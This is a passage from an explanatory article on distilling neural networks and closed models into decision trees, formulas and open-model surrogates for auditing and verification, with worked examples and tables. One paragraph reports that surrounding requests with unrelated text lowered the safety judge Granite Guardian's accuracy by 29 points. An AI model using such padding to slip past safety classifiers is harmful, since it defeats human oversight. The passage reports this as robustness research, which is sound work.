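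Bastani and colleagues also construct a case in which agreement with the teacher is a poor guide to reward. The teacher walks left along a corridor for several steps, then turns down to reach a prize of 30 points. A policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher on nine of its ten moves but misses the turn and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right agrees on only one move in ten but reaches a prize worth more than 29 points at the other end.

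VIPER produced a 769-node decision tree that got a perfect score on the Atari game Pong, using the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still don't offer the best available tradeoff between size and performance.

### The reward lost in the exchange

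In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled ten trained networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves, the end points where the tree gives its action. The table shows the average reward per episode and its spread for seven of the tasks. Each task has its own reward scale, and higher is always better.

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
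| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| Swimmer (simulated robot) | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| Pendulum | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
| LunarLander, separate thrust commands | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| LunarLander, continuous thrust | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d (walking robot) | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

The trees come close to the neural networks on most of the simple tasks but lose 44% of the reward on HalfCheetah and 54% on Walker2d. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves probably caused these losses. The tree's performance on Walker2d also varied widely between episodes, which the average doesn't show.

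Percentages like these depend heavily on the teacher, and a tree can lose little reward because its teacher was mediocre. Bastani and colleagues' HalfCheetah tree earned a reward of 4,014, only 4% less than their network's 4,189. But their network earned less than half as much as Ringer and Tokic's, and their tree, with 9,757 nodes, earned less than Ringer and Tokic's tree, which had at most 2,047. The two teams may have used different versions of the simulator.

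A weak teacher probably also explains the LunarLander result. The network scored 149 points, below the 200 usually required to count the task as solved. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better.

They then pruned the trees. Their most successful method removes the branches that the policy uses least, runs the smaller tree, and restores a branch if the reward drops too far. For most tasks the reward fell gradually as the tree shrank, then sharply past some point. On LunarLander with continuous thrust, the path was much less regular:

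| Leaves | Reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 51.9% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves beat the one with 126 by more than 40 points. Some of this could be luck, since the reward varied by 90 to 170 points between episodes. Anyone who picks the best tree from a long series like this should test it again on new episodes. Pruning by use is also risky for a machine that has to handle emergencies, because the branch for a rare emergency is among the least used. If the emergency doesn't come up in the test episodes, removing that branch won't lower the reward.

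### Better than the teacher, and different from it

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network to keep a simulated power grid running by switching the connections in its 14 substations. They distilled it into a tree of 199 nodes, using only states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. The tree's action matched the network's top-ranked action in 78.3% of test states. But the tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, while the network did so in 37. A random forest matched the network less often than the tree did, in 63.3% of states, but also kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 episodes.

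The network was only partly trained and still chose its actions partly at random, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state. Dmitruka and Freivalds consider this one likely reason for the improvement.

This tree would be a poor tool for auditing the network. Its first split tests how one element of the grid is connected, and most of its important inputs also describe connections, whereas the network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded.

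Reward can also leave out things an operator cares about. In one episode that the tree completed, it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so the episode counted as a success. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a student project, describe a similar problem with a tree that balances a pole. It succeeded in all 50 test episodes, as its teacher had. But a tree can apply only as many different forces as it has leaves, so it kept switching rapidly between pushing left and pushing right, where the network made small, smooth corrections. On a real machine that would wear out the motor. (Their figures for the pole's angle are unreliable, because the swings they report are larger than the angle at which an episode is supposed to end.)

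### Proofs about trees

Formal verification proves that a controller has a property, such as never hitting a wall, for every starting state in a stated range, while testing covers only a sample of those states. Decision trees suit verification because each path is a short list of conditions on the inputs that ends in a fixed action. If the physics is simple enough, a program called a solver can check whether the controller can ever fail, with the question expressed as a long formula.

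Bastani and colleagues did this for a simplified Pong, in which the player must stop a bouncing ball from leaving through the bottom of the screen. VIPER's tree had 31 nodes and, like its teacher, played perfectly in tests. But the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and missed the ball. Bastani and colleagues found the region where the tree chose badly and added one question at the top of the tree to make it act more safely there. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took under five seconds.

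The network didn't have this fault, so auditing it through the tree would have raised a false alarm. The proof doesn't show that the network is correct either, and Bastani and colleagues say they can't know whether the network has other faults.

A safety proof for a decision tree also holds for the neural network it replaces if both are deterministic and choose the same action in every state the tree can reach, because they then follow identical paths. Once they disagree, the network may enter a state that the proof doesn't cover.

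### Eighteen properties of a drone team

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to verify neural networks using decision trees distilled from them. The networks steer simulated drones that exchange messages while searching a 20-by-20 grid for three targets. For each drone, they fitted a tree to 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes. With a maximum depth of 15, a tree had about 1,800 internal nodes and agreed with its network on 97.9% of 20,000 held-out decisions. These trees had added inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of neighbours within range, because agreement was only 78.2% with the raw observations alone.

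A program called PRISM then calculated the probability of various events for a team of five. The team met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five safety requirements. Farooq and Iqbal also ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and published results for some of the properties.

| Property | Requirement | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
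| Leaving the permitted area | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Safe distance kept throughout | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Deadlock | at most 2% | 0.8% | – |
| Team stays in contact | at least 90% | 94.3% | – |
| All targets captured in 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The other failure was in dividing up roles between the drones, at 68.8% against a required 75%.

Farooq and Iqbal prove a limit on how far the networks can differ from the trees. If p is the probability of a bad event with the trees, H the number of steps and ε the rate of disagreement, the probability with the networks is at most

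p + Hε

For collisions, this gives a limit of 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the limit rules nothing out, as they acknowledge. It is this high because the formula has to assume that any disagreement could lead to a crash, and disagreements are common. If they occurred independently, a drone would have about a 99% chance of at least one in 200 steps.

Guaranteeing a collision risk below 1% this way requires the tree and network to disagree at most once in about 28,600 decisions. A test on 20,000 decisions couldn't establish that rate, even with no disagreements.

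The case for the networks' safety therefore depends on the simulations. Their results are reassuring, as is the fact that only 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were close to colliding. But the simulations ran the networks themselves, which does not require a decision tree.

Even for the trees, the calculation is weaker than the Pong proof. PRISM checked the drones two at a time and represented the others by statistics from 1,000 further simulated episodes. Farooq and Iqbal say that they don't claim the results are guaranteed upper limits.

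An operator who wants to rely on a proof should run the controller that the proof covers, which here would mean using the decision trees instead of the neural networks. The loss in performance looks modest in this case. By the figures above, the team would capture all the targets in about 44% of episodes instead of 48%. On a task like Walker2d, the switch would lose more than half the reward.

### Verifying the controller that runs

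In 2018, faster analysis was a good argument for converting a network controller into a decision tree. Bastani and colleagues timed the search for the smallest input change that would alter a Pong controller's action. For the tree, it took under three seconds per state. For a network, the leading tool of the time took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

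Verification of neural networks has improved since then. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to check the stability and safety of network controllers directly and how to train networks that are easier to check. A direct proof needs no surrogate, so there is no fidelity gap. Teams of communicating drones remain harder to verify because the number of joint states grows exponentially with team size.

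Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, start from a controller designed for verification. It learns by gradient descent, as a neural network does, but is exactly equivalent to a circuit of small lookup tables. It divides the possible states into a finite number of cells and takes one fixed action in each. Their program, ReachECO, calculates every state the machine could reach. If any is unsafe, the program works backwards to the last point where a different action would still have helped, since a car already going too fast can't avoid a crash by braking at the last moment. It then changes the action only in the cells concerned.

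This automates the kind of repair that the extra question made in the Pong tree. Kresse and colleagues repaired unsafe controllers on three test tasks. Their calculation is conservative, so a safe controller can fail it, but a controller that passes is safe as long as the model of the machine is right.

### Whether anyone can read a tree this large

A solver can easily handle a tree with 1,800 nodes, but a person might struggle to read it. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, say that trees as large as VIPER's are meant more for verification than for reading. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly distinguishes between listing the rules that led to an action, which is always possible, and doing the computation oneself, which people can't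 do with a deep tree.

Kohler and colleagues distinguish working out what a policy will do in a given state from reading the whole policy. With a tree, the second task can take much longer. If a person needs five seconds per question, following one decision through a drone's tree takes at most 75 seconds, because no path has more than 15 questions. Reading all 1,800 questions in the tree would take two and a half hours, and each of the five drones has its own tree.

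Studies with human readers are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues use the time a program takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. They first "unfold" each policy into plain Python, writing out every multiplication and comparison in sequence. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same results regardless of size, because fast library code hid the difference.

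After unfolding, trees were faster than neural networks, which matches earlier findings from studies with people. When compared by size, however, some networks did better than trees with a similar number of parameters. The policy that best balanced reward and readability was a small network on LunarLander and a tree on Pong. On Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs, none of the small policies met the standard for solving the game.

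The largest trees in that study had 128 nodes, so it didn't test trees as large as the drones'. But the same reasoning applies to them, because the size of the program grows with every node while the time for one decision grows only with depth. By these measures, a person can follow a single decision in a tree with thousands of nodes, but the whole tree is nearly unreadable.

The measures don't capture whether the questions mean anything to the reader. "Is another drone within two squares?" takes about as many bytes as a comparison between two obscure sensor values. Ringer and Tokic, who count leaves instead, acknowledge that their measure has the same weakness and call for studies with users.

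Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the parts of the tree that lead to likely collisions for the drones' auditors. These parts have 8 to 15 nodes, few enough to read, but they show only the dangers that the calculation has already found. Another option is to avoid large trees from the start. Marton and colleagues train a tree directly on reward, without a teacher, and their trees average 50.5 nodes after pruning, according to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026).

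Some evidence from human participants suggests that single paths are useful. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used DAgger to distill the behaviour of simulated rescue robots into a tree. A language model then turned the path for the robot's current state into a few sentences. Participants who read these explanations predicted the robot's next action more accurately than those who read explanations from the comparison methods, and found them as helpful as explanations by a human expert. As with refusal letters based on a surrogate, though, a correct prediction doesn't prove that the stated reason was right.

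## Avoiding the gap: identical trees and simple models trained on outcomes

The results for the drones' decision trees didn't carry over to their neural networks because the trees and networks sometimes disagreed. A decision tree can rarely match a neural network perfectly, but it can perfectly match a random forest or a set of boosted trees, which are themselves made of decision trees. An organisation can also avoid the gap by training a readable model on real outcomes instead of on another model's outputs.

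### Turning a forest into one tree

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents an algorithm that converts a forest into the smallest single tree with the same output for every possible input. Suppose a lender's forest has two trees. One refuses anyone with an income below 30,000, and the other refuses anyone who missed a payment this year. If the trees disagree, the lender refuses. Putting a copy of the second tree at each leaf of the first gives a single tree with four leaves, one for each row below.

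| Income below 30,000? | Missed a payment? | First tree | Second tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| No | No | Approve | Approve | Approve |

Low-income applicants get the same answer whether or not they missed a payment, so the tree doesn't need to split them by missed payments. Without that split, the tree has three leaves and still gives every applicant the same answer as the forest.

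This method always works, but the tree can become enormous. Ten trees with eight leaves each could produce 8¹⁰ leaves, which is over a billion. The algorithm therefore never builds the merged tree. It collects every cut-off that the forest uses, and these cut-offs divide the possible inputs into boxes. Within a box, the forest's answer never changes. For any block of boxes B, the smallest possible depth is

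depth(B) = 0, if the forest gives one answer throughout B

depth(B) = 1 + min over all cuts of max(depth(left part), depth(right part)), otherwise

The program stores the result for each block and reuses it. Nine cut-offs on each of eight inputs produce about 84 trillion blocks, but the program can rule out most of them without examining them.

Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest tree equivalent to a given forest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle with k conditions into a forest. Each condition has its own tree that checks it, and k − 1 other trees always output "false", so the majority vote is "true" only when all k conditions hold. The smallest equivalent tree is a single "false" leaf exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Even checking whether a given tree matches a given forest is NP-hard.

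### The size of an exact copy

The tests of the algorithm used six data sets and forests of ten trees, each at most three questions deep. The exact tree is by definition as accurate as its forest.

| Data | Leaves in forest | Leaves in exact tree | Leaves after pruning | Accuracy, forest and exact tree | Accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 36 | 95.3% | 94.6% |
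| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | 47 | 120 | 31 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| Credit (FICO) | 47 | 71 | 16 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Pulsar signals | 43 | 20 | 13 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 79 | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| Wheat seeds | 56 | 451 | 22 | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Average | 51 | 567 | 33 | 80.4% | 80.3% |

These trees have the smallest possible depth. When the program minimised the number of leaves instead, the average fell to 227 leaves, but the average running time rose from 7 seconds to almost 4 minutes. A quicker version took 0.3 seconds and still matched the forest exactly, but its trees were about a fifth larger than necessary.

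Pruning removes every question that has no training cases on one side. Many of these questions concern combinations that don't occur, such as pregnant men. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on all the training cases, but it is no longer guaranteed to agree on other inputs. On the breast cancer data, accuracy fell by 0.7 points, so the pruned tree must disagree with the forest on at least 0.7% of test cases. Vidal and colleagues don't report the agreement rate. Pruning therefore reopens the fidelity gap on unfamiliar inputs, which an auditor has most reason to check.

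Ten shallow trees also make a very small forest. For larger forests, it may be easier to keep the forest and shrink it. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) describes a method that discards some trees and reweights the others without changing any prediction. In *PACE*, Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues (2026) tried a related method on a 100-tree forest for the FICO credit data. They needed 58 trees to match the forest's answers everywhere, but only 3 when they allowed the answers to differ where the forest's vote was nearly tied.

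They argue that equally accurate models often disagree about such cases anyway, so the forest's choice is arbitrary and need not be preserved. That is reasonable for someone who wants a good credit model, but an auditor may disagree, because the nearly undecided cases are applicants close to the cut-off, who have the strongest grounds for disputing a refusal. *PINE* (2026) instead restricts the guarantee to inputs that resemble the data.

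Exact conversion also requires the forest's cut-offs. An outsider who has only past scores or query access can't use it.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that surrogates should not be used for decisions such as bail or medical treatment. A surrogate that always matched its teacher would make the teacher unnecessary. One that agrees with its teacher 90% of the time is wrong about the teacher's output in one case in ten. Using a surrogate also means checking two models for faults instead of one.

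The first half of this argument depends on the matching surrogate being readable. The exact breast cancer tree could replace its forest, but no doctor would read its 2,279 leaves. The pruned tree is short enough to read but no longer matches the forest on every input.

Rudin would train a readable model on outcomes from the start. She says that on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as age or income, this often costs no significant accuracy. Her best-known example is a list of three rules for the Broward County records. It predicts an arrest within two years for

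- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

and no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. A program called CORELS found the list in under a minute by minimising the error rate plus a fixed penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, a further rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

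Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of entries on a form with more than 130 entries, over half of all forms will contain an error. That overstates the risk for COMPAS, because its general score uses only about 26 items. At the same error rate, about a quarter of defendants would have an error in at least one of those items, compared with about 3% for the rule list, which needs three facts.

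In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models predicted just as well, and a team that entered one won a prize. In her own work on New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed in predictive performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Readable models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. In Liu and Yang's stroke models, too, the logistic regressions predicted about as well as the neural networks.

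Rudin's explanation is that a limited amount of data usually allows many different models to predict about equally well. If that set of models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. She offers this as a theory, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the simple model.

The exact trees give Rudin some unexpected support. Vidal and colleagues chose their six data sets because a ten-tree forest did significantly better on them than a single tree grown in the standard way. Their pruned trees, with 33 leaves on average, were almost exactly as accurate as the forests, so single trees of that accuracy existed and the standard program had not found them. But Vidal and colleagues derived these trees from an opaque model, which is not the method Rudin recommends.

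A readable model doesn't always have to be short. Rudin describes a lender that refuses anyone who meets at least one of a long list of conditions, such as "a short credit history and at least one bad past trade". Even if the list has hundreds of conditions, any condition the applicant meets is a true and sufficient reason for the refusal, though an applicant who meets two needs to hear about both.

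### Where simple models fall short

Vidal and Ferry reply that complex models predict better in many situations, and that people need a way to explain those models. They say single decision trees, even the best possible ones, are rarely competitive on complex tasks.

Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in image recognition. She proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, and calls a bird a sparrow because its head and throat resemble a known sparrow's. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. However, the network still learns what counts as a resemblance, which is as hard to audit as AsymMirai's encoder. Simpler models can also perform worse. AsymMirai lost about 0.05 of Mirai's AUC, and the distilled tree for a walking robot lost over half of its network's reward. Language tasks have no candidate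 for a simple model, because no short list of rules can write a letter or summarise a contract.

Her advice is also meant for people who can still choose their model. A defendant with a COMPAS score gains little from learning that three rules would have predicted as well, because those rules don't show how COMPAS scored him. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it, so outsiders lack the formula, not a simpler model. Until they have it, they can only examine COMPAS's outputs or build a surrogate.

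### The linearity score

Eshbaugh tested whether a faithful surrogate is also a good predictor. The linearity score is the R² between a neural network's outputs and those of the linear model that fits them best. A score of 1 means the network behaves like a linear model, whatever the data look like.

For two data sets, Eshbaugh also trained a linear model directly on the outcomes. The last three columns give R² against those outcomes.

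| Data | Linearity score | Network | Linear model trained on outcomes | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Artificial wavy curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The curve was a check that the score drops to about zero when no straight line can fit the network's output. On the insurance data, the surrogate captured 92% of the variation in the network's output, but it predicted costs worse than a linear regression fitted without the network. Eshbaugh mentions several such cases but gives figures for only this one.

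Eshbaugh argues that the network's advantage came from the part of its behaviour that a linear model can't express. This explains why the surrogate did no better than the ordinary regression, but not why it did worse.

If all the models are fitted and tested on the same large population, the gap between the surrogate and the regression equals the part of the network's error that a linear formula could correct. Here, a linear correction would have to remove 0.11 of the network's total error of 0.13, raising its R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hard to believe of a properly trained network. Some of the gap probably comes from the way Eshbaugh fitted the surrogate, or from differences between the training and test data.

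The same reasoning shows that, under these conditions, a linear surrogate can match but not outperform a linear model trained on outcomes, because standard regression already finds the best linear model. A tree-growing program, however, can gain from the extra cases that the opaque model labels, and TREPAN's trees mostly predicted better than trees grown directly from the data.

### Three models to compare before deployment

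Anyone planning to deploy a surrogate should therefore test three models on the same new cases with known outcomes: the teacher, the surrogate, and a model with the same form and size as the surrogate but trained directly on outcomes. This comparison does not use the surrogate's fidelity to the teacher.

| Result | Sensible choice |
|---|---|
| The directly trained model is about as accurate as the teacher | Deploy it and retire the teacher |
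| The surrogate is clearly better than the directly trained model | Deploy the surrogate, if the loss against the teacher is acceptable |
| The directly trained model is better than the surrogate | Keep the surrogate only for auditing the teacher |
| The teacher is far better than both | Keep the teacher, or use a readable model for some of the cases |

The directly trained model needs as much tuning as the other two. Rudin complains that researchers often put too little effort into the simple methods they compare their own with, which makes complex models look better than they are. For a controller, the directly trained model is a tree trained on reward without a teacher, like those of Marton and colleagues.

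Rudin has proposed requiring organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are. A stricter version would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. She warns that applying the ban too broadly could discourage companies from working in areas where machine learning might benefit society.

### Models that are readable for some people

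A hybrid model uses readable rules for some cases and sends the rest to an opaque model. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) describes an early version that balances accuracy, the simplicity of the rules, and "transparency", meaning the share of cases the rules decide.

*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) built hybrids either by training the opaque model first and choosing rules that could correct some of its mistakes, or by choosing the rules first and training the opaque model mainly on the remaining cases. On two census datasets, about income and employment, rules could decide around 70% of cases with no loss of accuracy.

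On the COMPAS data, a hybrid model reached 68.1% accuracy, better than the opaque model alone. Three simple rules decided 42.7% of cases, and a random forest decided the rest. One rule predicts that a person aged 30 or over with no prior crimes will not reoffend. Ferry and colleagues think that handing easy cases to simple rules keeps the forest from overfitting.

There is no fidelity gap for the people the rules cover, because the rules themselves decide those cases. Faults in the rules are also easy to spot without a surrogate. One of the employment hybrids has a rule that older women are not employed. But the opaque model decides the cases that simple rules handle badly. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (2026) does this by design, using the opaque model only where no accurate simple one can be found. An auditor still has to examine the opaque model's decisions by other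 means, and they may contain most of the errors.

*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) finds that hybrids with nearly equal accuracy often differ in whether they send the same person to the readable part or the opaque part, so who gets a readable decision can be a matter of luck. This happens most at middling levels of transparency, where both parts decide many cases. If a lender's hybrid sent a rejected applicant to the opaque part, the lender would have to reconstruct the reasons, whereas an equally accurate hybrid might have given her the exact rule behind the rejection.

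## Language models: simpler or more open models as stand-ins

Hybrid models work on tables, where every case has the same columns and the answer is yes or no. A language model reads and writes free text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. TREPAN could generate new cases by drawing a value for each column, but a paragraph has no columns. Two prompts with the same meaning can also get different answers.

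Open-ended outputs are also hard to compare. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, so an exact match is too strict. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a small network to convert each answer into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. This works for short factual answers, but it can miss a single "not" that reverses the meaning of a long one.

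The strongest models are available only through a company's interface, which at best returns the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces return no log-probabilities. Queries also cost money, and Liu and colleagues estimate that explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers with LIME takes 50,000 queries and over $100.

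An auditor can narrow the task until a readable surrogate fits it, or keep the full task and study a second language model with public weights.

### Medical predictions as a formula

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) narrowed the task in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. Their teachers are three language models, all now several generations old: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, by contrast, a language model did the auditing.

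For each task, Han and colleagues invented 20,000 patients. They drew each fact independently, from a range wide enough to include abnormal values, and described the patient in a sentence beginning, for example, "64 year old female, without diabetes". The models had to answer with one number in a fixed format. Two tasks were to estimate the ten-year risks of cardiovascular disease and of stroke, each from about 20 risk factors, and each model answered ten times per patient. The other two were to estimate kidney function and lung function, each from four facts including race, and each model answered once per patient.

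The surrogate for most tasks was a linear regression. For kidney function, they used the form of the standard clinical equation, in which the factors multiply:

kidney function = μ × (creatinine terms) × γ^age × δ (if female) × ε (if Black)

Taking logarithms turns this into a linear regression too. If ε is 1, race makes no difference. In the equation doctors used from 2009, ε was 1.159. Medical societies have since rejected the adjustment, and the 2021 version has no race term.

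R² was 0.68 to 0.88 for cardiovascular risk, 0.80 to 0.88 for stroke, 0.84 to 0.96 for kidney function and 0.72 to 0.98 for lung function. It was calculated on the same answers used to fit the formulas. This hardly inflates the figures, because there were 20,000 patients and so few coefficients, but they apply only to invented patients described in this one template.

The table shows how the estimates differed when the word "Black" was used instead of "White". Lung capacity here is the volume of air a person can force out after a deep breath.

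| Estimate | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | × 1.153 | × 1.227 | × 1.008 |
| Lung capacity, men | −0.013 litres | −0.438 litres | −0.236 litres |
| Lung capacity, women | −0.162 litres | −0.357 litres | −0.161 litres |

Suppose Claude estimates a white patient's kidney function at 52. Its surrogate predicts that Claude would estimate about 64 for a Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine. Doctors usually diagnose chronic kidney disease when the figure stays below 60, so the Black patient's disease could go unnoticed. Gemini's kidney estimates barely depended on race, but its lung estimates did, so finding little racial dependence on one question doesn't show that a model will behave the same way on another.

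This is much better evidence about race than anyone has for COMPAS. The prompt contained every fact the language model had about the patient, whereas the COMPAS data lacked the questionnaire answers. Han and colleagues also assigned race at random, so it could not be a proxy for anything else. Because of that random assignment, an auditor could get nearly the same race effect without a surrogate, by comparing the average answers for Black and white patients. The formula also lets the auditor compare its coefficients directly with those in the old equation.

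Some of the other findings are weaker. In Gemini's formula, cardiovascular risk falls slightly as uric acid rises, although doctors associate high uric acid with more disease. The effect is 0.046 percentage points per unit, which is too small to matter to a patient and may be due to chance. Han and colleagues fitted the regression to all 200,000 answers, but the ten answers about each patient are not independent. If the ten were identical, the correct confidence interval would be about three times as wide as the published one and would include zero. A more important finding is that diabetes adds 14.6 percentage points of risk in GPT-4's formula but 4.9 in Gemini's.

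The surrogates also hide flaws in the language models they imitate. When Han and colleagues queried the language models directly, the estimates bunched around certain values, and the same prompt could get different answers. The formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs and spreads its estimates evenly. Han and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one for someone who plans to use the formula instead of the language model. But an auditor who reads only the formula would not learn that a doctor querying the language model might get two different risk estimates for the same patient.

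As a check, Han and colleagues applied the cardiovascular formulas to 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The formulas ranked people by risk slightly better than a standard clinical tool did, with a concordance index (a measure related to AUC) of 0.732 to 0.740 against 0.727. They argue that poor predictions would have made the coefficients irrelevant. But this check measures the formulas' accuracy, not their fidelity to the language models.

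Han and colleagues say the method can flag errors and biases, but warn that finding none does not prove there are none. The analyst chooses the inputs, so the method would miss a bias that depends on a patient's name or way of speaking if the inputs leave those out.

### Rules for a model that judges text

Free text is harder to reduce to a list of inputs. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, language models that decide whether a request is harmful. For each request, another language model suggests reasons for and against the verdict. LIME finds the words that affected the verdict most, and a checker discards any reason that those words don't support. The method then merges similar reasons into rules such as "harmful if the text asks how to make a weapon, despite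 a video game setting".

The rules agreed with the judges on 57% to 98% of requests, depending on the judge and the data set. Some of the highest figures come from data sets made up of harmful requests, where a surrogate that labeled every request harmful would also do well. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, agreement was 74% for Granite Guardian and 60% for LlamaGuard.

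Gajcin and colleagues then pasted unrelated text around the requests. On one data set, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. The rules therefore did not reproduce a serious weakness in the judge, although Gajcin and colleagues report this result as robustness. The rules were also hard to use. Nine people who had read them predicted the judge's verdict correctly 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

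### Four levels of agreement

Chlenski and colleagues at Meta kept the closed model's task and asked when an open model can explain the closed one. Unlike the usual surrogates, their open models were not trained on the closed model's outputs. The hope is that language models trained on similar text work in similar ways.

They mostly used questions with a few fixed answers, such as "true" or "false", so that one number could sum up the output. A language model gives each token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities:

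log P(token) = score(token) − C

C is the same for every token. The interface doesn't reveal it, but it cancels out in the log-odds:

log P(true) − log P(false) = score(true) − score(false)

Where an interface returns no log-probabilities, an auditor could estimate the log-odds by repeating the question and counting the answers. This works badly when the model nearly always gives the same answer. If it answers "true" 99% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 repeats will contain no "false", and the log-odds then cannot be calculated from the counts.

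The attribution of a sentence is the change in log-odds when the researchers remove it from the prompt:

attribution = log-odds with the sentence − log-odds without it

Chlenski and colleagues define four levels of fidelity, and measure each as a squared correlation, r², which ignores differences in scale.

| Level | What it compares | Whose internals it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The two models' log-odds | Neither model's |
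| Attribution | The two models' attributions | Neither model's |
| Mechanistic | Internal signals in the two models | Both models' |
| Cross-level | The open model's internal signals with the closed model's attributions | The open model's |

One internal signal is attention, which measures how much a model draws on each part of the prompt as it computes the answer. The others describe how the model's last layer changes after the removal of a sentence. If Δz is that change and v is the direction that separates "true" from "false", then

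attribution = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(angle between Δz and v)

A sentence can therefore cause a large internal change without affecting the answer, if the change is at right angles to v.

### The same answers from different words

Suppose two language models classify customer messages as complaints or praise. The messages are "The delivery was late and the driver was rude" and "The delivery was early and the driver was polite". Both models give the first message log-odds of 3 for "complaint", a probability of about 95%, and the second log-odds of −3, so prediction fidelity is perfect, with an r² of 1.

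Now remove one word at a time. The open model turns out to depend on the delivery and the closed model on the driver.

| Word removed | Attribution, open model | Attribution, closed model |
|---|---|---|
| late | 3 | 0 |
| rude | 0 | 3 |
| early | −3 | 0 |
| polite | 0 | −3 |

The correlation between the two columns is zero, so attribution fidelity is zero. An auditor who studied the open model would report that the closed one detects late deliveries. But if a customer writes that the delivery was late and the driver was polite, the closed model will classify the message as praise.

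### Agreement among eleven models

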